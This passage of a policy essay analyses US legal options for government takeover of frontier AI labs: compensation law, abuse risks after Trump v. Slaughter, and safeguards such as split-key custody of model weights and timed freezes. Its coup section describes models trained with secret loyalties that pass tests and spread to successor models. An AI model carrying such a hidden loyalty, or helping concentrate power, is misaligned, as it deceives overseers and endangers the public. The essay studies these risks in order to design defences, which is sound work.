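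The other shareholders are the main problem with this plan. If the government paid $14 billion for the two control shares and then ran the lab in a way that halved its value, investors would lose $700 billion without having sold anything. Porcaro thinks their claim for compensation might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors don't have to maximise profits, and it warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. But investors who accepted that risk from independent trustees didn't necessarily accept it from the government. A court could treat the purchase of the control shares as a way of avoiding payment for the rest. Porcaro also expects judges to be sceptical of such a novel approach.

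The argument is still useful for thinking about conservatorship, which suspends the owners' votes without buying their shares. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have very little control to lose, since the founders can outvote them all. If a conservator kept the business healthy and returned it promptly, these shareholders might lose almost nothing.

### Leaving out the value of the future

New Consensus would reduce the price in a different way, by changing how the government values the whole company. Its Won't Get Fooled Again Act bars officials from using the market price or expected income. Officials would instead value physical assets at liquidation prices, add "proven" intellectual property (patents and software that have already earned revenue) and subtract debts. Goodwill, including the value of the brand, would count as zero.

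Here is how the rule might work for two invented labs:

| $ billion | Solvent lab | Insolvent lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 | 2 |
| Chips and equipment, at liquidation value | 10 | 5 |
| Software and models that have earned revenue | 30 | 15 |
| Unreleased model and expected growth | 0 | 0 |
| Debts | −30 | −60 |
| Assets minus debts under the rule | 50 | −38 |
| Payment to shareholders | 50 | 0 |
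| Stock-market value of the shares | 500 | 3 |

The rule makes little difference for the insolvent lab. Its shares are worth $3 billion only because buyers hope for a recovery, and they would be worth nothing after an ordinary liquidation. The solvent lab's shareholders would lose $450 billion compared with the market price. The unreleased model might be the company's most valuable asset, but the government would pay nothing for it because it has earned no revenue.

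New Consensus reasonably wants to stop taxpayers from paying bubble prices. It also intended its rule for failed companies, although its conservatorship would cover companies that are only "likely to fail". Courts can avoid bubble prices without ignoring future profits completely, because they already exclude purely speculative value and could use an independent estimate of those profits if the share price looked absurd.

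A court would probably reject the rule for a solvent lab because the Supreme Court rejected something similar in 1893. Congress had authorised the purchase of a lock and dam from the Monongahela Navigation Company, but told officials not to pay for the company's right to collect tolls. The Court held that Congress can decide what to take, but judges decide what compensation is just. Much of the lock and dam's value came from the tolls, just as much of a lab's value comes from its future revenue.

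The Court also took a broad view of value in 1949, in a case about the Army's temporary takeover of the Kimball Laundry in Omaha during the Second World War. The laundry couldn't serve its usual customers during the takeover and lost some of them. The Court said the owners could claim for this lost business as well as for the use of the building and machines. The lost business is close to the goodwill that New Consensus would value at zero. A lab's customers can also switch to a rival much more easily than the laundry's customers could in wartime Omaha.

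### Insolvent, unsafe and captured labs

Courts would probably uphold a well-drafted receivership law for an insolvent lab. The Constitution gives Congress power over bankruptcy, and owners whose shares are already worthless have little to claim. Lenders could be a bigger problem. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a law because it took away too many rights from lenders who already held farm mortgages. A company that had lent against a lab's chips could make a similar argument if a receiver kept using the chips without paying. The law should therefore guarantee creditors at least what they would get in an ordinary liquidation, and apply any harsher rules only to new loans.

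The government could fairly easily defend a short freeze on an unsafe lab's weights, even if it paid no compensation. A long conservatorship would be riskier. If a lab worth $500 billion lost a fifth of its value under government control, the owners would have a reason to sue for $100 billion. The government would have a decent defence if it could prove the danger and had done only what was needed to reduce it. If the lab turned out not to be dangerous, or officials had used it for their own projects, the government might have to pay most of that sum. That risk would give a cautious Treasury Secretary a good reason to try a freeze first, though one who wanted the lab badly enough might not be deterred by a payment that was years away.

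A captured lab should be the cheapest to deal with, because returning control to the proper board takes nothing from the shareholders. The insiders would deserve a quick hearing, but they can't demand payment for power they had no right to hold. Delaware's Court of Chancery can already decide who the lawful directors of a Delaware company such as Anthropic are and, in some deadlocks, appoint a custodian. A federal law could also let a judge freeze the weights while the court decides. Restoring the proper board's control would be harder if the insiders also held lawful control shares, as Anthropic's founders do. A court could suspend those votes for a few weeks, as a Dutch court did at Nexperia, but cancelling them permanently would take the founders' property and might require payment.

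## Would the power itself concentrate control, and what could limit it?

A law for taking over AI labs would be most dangerous in the hands of a government that wanted a powerful model for itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. A resolution law would give officials a lawful way to take custody of a lab's most capable models, including ones the public has never used.
2. People who seize power illegally, or refuse to give it up, need soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. Sufficiently capable models could do much of that work instead.
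3. Officials with custody could make the models obey them, or use them without outsiders knowing.
4. The law could therefore help officials do exactly what it was meant to stop a lab's insiders from doing.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the general case for the second and third premises in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They worry that heads of state and military officials, as well as leaders of AI companies, could use AI to take over a country, in a small group or even alone. They describe three ways this could happen.

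AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Troops may refuse a general's order to fire on a crowd, but a machine trained to obey the general wouldn't. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, so a leader might not need to automate much of the army.

Someone with access to a model's training could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests while serving a particular person. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

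Finally, a group could have exclusive access to a model much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons. The group would not need to tamper with the model's loyalties, because nobody else would have anything to match it.

A takeover could make all of these easier. A conservator could order a lab to retrain its model, and if researchers resigned in protest, fewer people would be left to notice a hidden change. The security measures taken in the first weekend to prevent theft would also keep out potential witnesses, and might leave only a handful of officials able to use the most dangerous models.

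The first premise holds for any law that gives officials custody. The second is the weakest at present, because nobody has an automated army and a frontier model still needs engineers and cloud hosts, who could refuse to help. But laws last much longer than models. The Dutch minister used a 1952 act at Nexperia, so Congress should judge a law for AI labs against the models of 2040 as well as today's.

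The third premise depends partly on how many labs are near the frontier. If four labs have similar models, seizing one doesn't give the government a monopoly. A seizure might do so if one lab is far ahead, or if the law lets officials take several labs at once.

### Would three keys still be a check?

One safeguard is to require several bodies to agree, as Title II does with the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury Secretary. This works best when they decide independently. If each of the three would independently approve an abusive takeover half the time, all three would approve it only one time in eight. But if they all follow the President, the extra approvals give no protection against an abusive takeover the President wants.

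The Supreme Court made the second situation much more likely on 29 June 2026, when it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the year before, although the law let him dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Six of the nine justices held that this limit violated the separation of powers, and overruled a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who answers to the voters, so the officials who use that power must answer to the President.

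The ruling directly concerned only the FTC. But under a test quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. Taking over a private lab would clearly meet that test. The service concludes that the President can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions at will.

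The ruling is a problem for proposals to have an independent commission of AI experts approve takeovers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices' list of agencies whose heads could lose protection from removal includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a technical regulator that an AI commission might copy. Nine months before the ruling, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a board of technical experts for a government-run AI project, with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. A President could now probably fire the members of such a board for refusing approval.

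The Federal Reserve is the exception. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, after Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused her of mortgage fraud. Five Supreme Court justices let her stay while the case continues in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*. They relied on a tradition of independent central banking dating to the 1780s. They also held that the President must give governors some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline before deciding whether to dismiss them.

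Cook's victory was narrow because the majority declined to define what counts as sufficient cause, as Semafor reported, and allowed the President to try again. In August 2026 the White House told her that Trump was considering another attempt, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. Black Information Network's *Trump Tries Again To Remove Lisa Cook After Supreme Court Blocked Firing* (2026) reports that Cook argues the allegations don't provide legal grounds for firing her. Pulte's role is awkward for supporters of conservatorship because his agency is the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and his accusation set off the attempt to remove someone who votes on whether to turn one of the three keys.

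The FDIC's board has a different problem with empty seats. The law provides for five directors and reserves two seats for people outside the majority party. When the Senate confirmed the current chair, Travis Hill, only three directors were serving: Hill, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould and Russell Vought, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (American Banker, *Travis Hill confirmed as FDIC chair*). In June 2026 Democratic senators pressed the White House to fill the other two seats, but it had announced no plans to nominate Democrats (American Banker, *Senate Dems press White House to fill vacancies on FDIC, NCUA*). Two seats were also empty for about nine months under President Biden, but he then nominated two Republicans, including Hill.

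In October 2025, Gould told the FDIC's board that he was excited to work with Hill and Vought "to advance the President's agenda" (OCC, 2025). An appointee can properly share the President's aims, but doing so makes that appointee a poor check on the President.

| Key | Votes needed | Can the President dismiss the voters at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 5 of 7, with every seat filled | No, but nobody has defined what justifies a dismissal |
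| FDIC board, as of June 2026 | 2 of 3 | Almost certainly |
| Treasury Secretary | 1 | Yes |

Three determined governors could therefore still block a Title II takeover. Congress probably could not give the Federal Reserve the same role for AI labs. In a footnote to *Cook*, the majority warned that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve more regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding whether a model is too good at hacking has very little to do with monetary policy. The insolvency of a lab that owed banks hundreds of billions of dollars would be closer to the Federal Reserve's work.

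The exception may not be very stable either. Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks important questions remain about how much executive power the Federal Reserve can use while its governors have this protection. If Congress gave the governors a vote on AI labs, a future President might have a new argument for firing them.

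Consent from officials whom the President can fire still has some value. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The Attorney General resigned rather than comply and his deputy also refused, but a third official carried out the order the same evening. The public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency, but that took almost ten months, while someone who wanted a lab's weights could copy them in a few hours.

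Congress can also change the voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums, which require a minimum number of members to be present, and supermajorities, which can give the minority party a veto. Title II's two-thirds rule counts only serving members, so empty seats make a takeover easier. A better rule would count every seat. If a five-member commission needed four votes and the President fired the two opposition members, the remaining three couldn't take over a lab until the Senate confirmed another member.

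But this rule might leave the country without a working takeover power when it needed one. Given the FDIC's vacancies in June 2026, it would have blocked any takeover, justified or abusive.

### When the state is also a customer

A government that takes over a lab to repair it may also want other things from it. If a federal conservator had been running Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon, the government would have been on both sides of the negotiation. The conservator could have dropped the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude in an afternoon, and the public might have seen only a routine contract change.

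The government's interest in keeping control would also grow over time. Once several agencies had built their systems around a seized model, each would have a reason to argue that the lab wasn't ready to go back to its owners. The government was still finding new purposes for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after 18 years of conservatorship, which shows that this can happen even without military uses.

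A government that owns shares in one lab would also have a financial motive to put a rival into conservatorship at a damaging time, such as the week before a major release. Even if the government believed the rival was dangerous, the rival and a judge would have good reason to doubt its sincerity.

Alexander Hamilton had a similar worry in 1790, according to the majority opinion in *Cook*. He wanted the government to own part of the First Bank of the United States, but thought the bank needed private directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Congress agreed, and the directors answered only to private stockholders. This arrangement suits a bank the government helped found better than a company it has taken over, because a conservator who displaces the owners is plainly using government power.

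Congress could deal with much of the conflict of interest through narrower rules. It could forbid a conservator to sign new government contracts or loosen the terms of existing ones, and require the Treasury to sell any shares it holds in AI companies before officials could use the takeover power. It could also bar defense and intelligence agencies from choosing the conservator. Nearly every large agency will probably be a customer of some lab, so Congress couldn't insist that the agency making the choice have no interest at all.

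### What supporters can answer

Supporters of a resolution law can point out that a lab's insiders already have this kind of control, with fewer checks than a conservator would face. A few executives can decide who uses an unreleased model and what it learns to do. Davidson and colleagues worry about such people as much as about politicians. This is a good reason to doubt that the models are in safe hands as long as the government stays away.

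The risk from insiders is a better argument for returning a captured lab quickly to its proper board than for letting officials keep it. The government, unlike a lab's executives, commands an army and decides whom to prosecute. It can arrest a lab's chief executive, and no one could easily do the same to the government. Power is now divided among several labs and between the labs and the state, and a takeover would combine some of it.

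Another answer is that officials already improvise, as they did against Anthropic in 2026, and they might go further under the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the President might be able to direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would have much the same effect as nationalising the labs, without taking over any of them. Whether the President could do this without approval from Congress or the courts is contested.

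So voting down a resolution law wouldn't protect labs from an abusive President. But passing one would give such a President custody of the weights and a good chance of winning in court, both of which a President now lacks.

The most convincing answer is that a statute can limit officials as well as empower them. Congress could precisely define the grounds for taking control of a lab, make the statute the only lawful way to do it, and give the lab a right to sue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach to restricting dangerous models. A careful law might leave labs better protected than Anthropic was against the export-control order of June 2026.

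Congress gave the FTC broad powers on the understanding that its members would be independent. In *Slaughter*, the Court took away that independence but left the powers, which the President now controls. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, noted that a President would probably veto any attempt to take the powers back, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses. Congress would have the same difficulty if it had to repair a badly damaged AI law.

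Congress can partly remedy this with a non-severability clause, which would end the takeover power if a court struck down one of the main limits on it. Courts usually follow such clauses, though not always, and this one would discourage a President from asking a court to remove the limits.

### Which limits would work?

After *Slaughter*, federal judges are the most important officials in Washington whom the President can't fire, so requiring a court order should be a stronger check than requiring another agency's signature. A judge reviewing the takeover of a lab should have a wider role than under Title II, and be able to ask whether the government is punishing the company for its opinions. The answer won't always be clear, since two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motives towards Anthropic.

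*Cook* also shows that a victory on procedure may achieve little, because the government can correct its mistake and start again. A law for labs could require new evidence before officials file a second petition. It should also leave out the rule in bank law that stops courts from restraining a receiver, at least where a lab accuses the receiver of misusing the lab's models.

A court could choose the receiver as well. The Constitution lets Congress give courts the power to appoint "inferior officers", who work under someone else's supervision. By tradition, whoever appoints an officer can also dismiss them. But the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have left open whether the President could directly remove an officer appointed by a court. A receiver who only carried out a judge's orders would have a stronger case against removal by the President than one who also made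 policy on AI.

Judges can also be slow to give control back. In 2006 a federal court put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver, and the receivership lasted well over a decade. A receiver appointed by a court needs an end date as much as one appointed by an agency.

How well an expiry date limits the power depends on who can extend it. American Presidents renewed the national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades after 1979, because renewing it took only a notice from the White House. Congress can't give itself a veto over each extension, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress has to pass a law to overturn an executive decision, and the President can veto that law. With a firm expiry date, officials would need a new law to keep control of a lab beyond, say, 90 days, so they would lose control if Congress did nothing.

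Officials could keep a copy of the weights after their powers expire, so the law would also need to ban them from using the models for their own purposes or retraining them. The lab's ordinary service, testing and security repairs could continue. On the first night, an outside body could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. A matching fingerprint at the end would show that the lab was getting the same model back, but not whether anyone had used the model in the meantime or retrained a copy elsewhere, so inspectors would also need the access logs.

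The ban on retraining would be a problem at an unsafe lab whose model was misaligned, because retraining might be needed to fix it. An exception could require the conservator to publish the aim of the retraining and let outside evaluators test the model before and after. Hastings-Woodhouse wants different people to measure and manage risk, and wants the project to have a plan ready for an internal power grab. Both would make sense here, although the evaluators could also miss a well-hidden secret loyalty.

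A stronger protection is to prevent any single official from accessing the weights. The lab would encrypt them and split the key among five custodians, any three of whom could rebuild it. The key would be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian would get one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two custodians together would learn nothing about the key.

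Suppose an abusive government had a 30% chance of winning over each of the five custodians. If they decided independently, it would get the three it needed about 16% of the time. In a genuine emergency, if each custodian had a 10% chance of being unreachable, too few would be available less than 1% of the time. Both figures assume independence, and five federal officials whom the President could fire would behave more like one custodian. A better group might include a court officer, a state official, the lab's proper board, a cloud host and a university.

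Split keys protect weights in storage, but a model that is answering customers must be unencrypted in the memory of thousands of chips, where the machines' operators might be able to copy it. So this safeguard works best for an unreleased model or one the receiver has switched off. The lab would also have to set it up before any takeover, so inspectors have good reason to ask for it early.

Requiring notice to Congress is the least burdensome safeguard. It makes a secret takeover illegal and gives members a reason to hold hearings, though it can't stop a takeover. A classified briefing for four or five people who can't discuss it would achieve much less.

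Trying milder steps first also limits what an abusive government can gain, because an order to stop copying weights doesn't give officials a model to use. But officials may use a power more casually because it is mild. A President who wanted to frighten a lab could order a freeze every few weeks, so the law should limit how often officials can repeat one.

| Safeguard | Unsafe lab | Captured lab | Abusive government | Delay it adds |
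|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of several bodies | A useful second opinion | Adds little to a court's ruling on who the proper board is | Weak if the President can fire them all | Hours to weeks |
| Court review | Judges may struggle with technical evidence | Works well, because the dispute is about legal authority | Strong while officials obey the courts | About three days, or none if it comes afterwards |
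| Expiry that only Congress can extend | May come before the repairs are finished | Good fit, because the job should be short | Strong against staying, useless against copying | None |
| Ban on using or retraining models | Gets in the way if the model needs retraining | Costs almost nothing | Strong if outsiders can inspect the logs | None |
| Several custodians | Protects stored weights but not a running model | Can stop insiders from locking others out, if set up early | Strong if the custodians are truly independent | Hours |
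| Receiver named by a court | Needs a list of technically able candidates | Works well | Better than an agency's choice, though the law is unsettled | One to three days |
| Notice to Congress | Little effect | Little effect | Exposes abuse but doesn't stop it | None |
| Milder steps first | Often enough if the problem is security | Can protect the weights while a court decides | Limits the damage, but officials may overuse them | Days or weeks, if officials must wait to see whether they work |

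### Paying for checks with time

Most of the stronger checks take time, and a lab's insiders could use that time to copy the weights. This matters less if officials can freeze copying first. To illustrate with invented figures, insiders who know that a takeover is coming might have a 10% chance each day of getting a copy out, and a freeze imposed by the cloud hosts might cut this to 1%.

| Time spent on checks | Chance of a leaked copy without a freeze | Chance with a freeze |
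|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 1% |
| 3 days | 27% | 3% |
| 14 days | 77% | 13% |

Besides protecting the weights, a freeze removes the best argument for acting without a judge. With a freeze in place, a three-day court hearing adds only about two percentage points of risk compared with a one-day procedure. Without one, a three-day hearing looks reckless, and officials could reasonably demand the power to take over first and justify it afterward. Two weeks looks too long in either case.

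One official could order the freeze on a Friday night, with immediate notice to Congress and automatic expiry after 72 hours. If a model was doing serious harm, the official could also order the lab to switch it off for the same period. A mistaken order would disrupt the lab for a weekend, and Anthropic recovered from a much longer interruption in June. Officials would need a court order to install a conservator, replace the managers or open the encrypted weights, because those decisions are the hardest to undo.

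This arrangement is slower than a bank closure and would sometimes be too slow. A freeze does little if the insiders already have a copy of the weights elsewhere or control their own data centre. If thieves are copying the weights, the lab may need new security engineers immediately. The law could let the official send in a security team during the 72 hours, as long as its members had no authority to run the models for anyone else.

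None of these limits can physically stop a President who is willing to disobey the courts. The US marshals who enforce federal judges' orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the President. A lot would then depend on the lab's engineers and the cloud hosts, who would still have to hand over the weights and keep the machines running. Congress could make it a crime to give the weights to any official without a court order, and protect people who refuse. Engineers would then know which orders were lawful. This safeguard would weaken as labs automated their work, because fewer people would be in a position to refuse.
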